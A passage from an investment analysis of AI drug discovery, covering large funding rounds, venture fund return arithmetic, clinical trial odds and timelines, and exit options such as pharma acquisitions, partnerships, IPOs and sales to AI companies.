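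The success rate of AI-discovered drugs depends on which drugs count. If AI must have both chosen the target and designed the molecule, rentosertib qualifies but zasocitinib and REC-994 don't, leaving too few drugs to calculate a useful rate. A looser definition gives a larger sample but includes drugs that chemists might have found without AI. The strict definition is mostly irrelevant to investors, since patients and buyers don't care how a company found its drug, but it matters to anyone who uses past successes to argue that the next AI drug startup deserves a higher price.

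### How an early investor could make money

Investors are funding AI drug discovery without waiting for better evidence that it works. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, bringing its total to $7.7 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). It has not yet tested a drug in people, though Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports good preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases. Chai Discovery, which makes models for designing drugs, raised $400 million in July at a valuation of $3.8 billion, about three times its previous one (Dina, 2026, *Chai Discovery raises $400M as AI drug discovery booms*). Warp had about 20 employees and no publicly known customers when its October round valued it at $865 million.

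Chemistry's checks of $5 million to $30 million don't go far in rounds like these. Its largest would have been 0.6% of Isomorphic's November round. In Warp's, it would have bought

$$\frac{30}{865} = 3.5\%,$$

and Warp would have to sell for $14.4 billion for that stake to return the $500 million fund, even without dilution. Chemistry's specialist competitor Dimension now has an $800 million third fund, according to Fidler (2026), in *Dimension restocks with $800M to capitalize on AI’s ‘rapid ascent’*.

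Ordinary biotech startups are cheaper, but the fund probably can't wait for their drugs to reach the market. If a startup began work in January 2027, chose its molecule in 13 months, as Insilico does on average, and spent another 95 months on trials, it would finish in January 2036, close to the fund's planned end. That schedule includes no time for animal tests. If development after choosing the molecule took 10 years, as it did in 2025, trials would end in 2038. Trials also cost more than an early investor can pay. The cancer review cites an average of $670.8 million, more than Chemistry's whole fund, for taking a cancer drug through all three phases, including the cost of failures.

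Early investors in biotech therefore usually try to sell before approval. They can sell the company or a single drug to a large drug maker after phase 2. Takeda bought zasocitinib from Nimbus for $4 billion upfront in 2023, before the phase 3 trials. Gardner (2026) still identifies the drug by that price in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. It was an excellent sale, but Nimbus had started in 2009, so its first investors had waited longer than most venture funds last.

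Even a sale that large might not pass Shen's test. With the 10% stake assumed earlier for a successful company, a $4 billion sale would bring Chemistry $400 million. Biotech startups have to sell a lot of shares to pay for trials, so Chemistry's stake may be closer to 5%, which would bring in $200 million. That would still be about 13 times a $15 million investment. Drug companies can be good investments for Chemistry, but very few are likely to return the whole fund.

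The odds of reaching such a sale are also fairly low. At the industry's average success rates, a drug entering phase 1 has a 13% chance of passing both phase 1 and phase 2. With IQVIA's phase 1 rate for AI programs, the chance is 21%. If Chemistry backed four startups that each got one drug into trials, the chance that at least one drug would pass phase 2 would be 43% at the average rates and 61% with the higher phase 1 rate. So AI could make a noticeable difference to a small group of biotech investments even if it never improved success rates in phase 2. But four $15 million checks would use 15% of the money the fund can invest, and there would be a good chance that none of the investments became a major success.

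Partnerships can bring in money sooner. In March 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, according to IntuitionLabs, but only $115 million was upfront. The other 96% depends on later events, such as whether drugs succeed. The cash goes to the startup, but its investors still benefit because the startup can sell fewer shares and show other buyers that a large company values its work.

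A startup can also go public before it has an approved drug, as Insilico has done in Hong Kong. Investors can then sell their shares, but not always at a good price. Recursion went public in 2021, and its shares had lost most of their value by the time it stopped developing REC-994.

The newest kind of exit, a sale to an AI company, suits Chemistry better. Fidler reports that Anthropic has bought one of the 35 companies Dimension has backed. An AI company that buys a biology startup presumably wants its staff, data or models, so the sale doesn't have to wait for a trial. Startups that sell software, data or lab work to drug companies also have customers long before anyone knows whether the drugs work. The partners know this kind of business from software, and it fits Shen's description of physical AI much better than a company whose value depends on one drug. A fund with about 30 investments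 and no known experience in biology would do well to start with such companies, if it can find them before their valuations rise to Warp's level.
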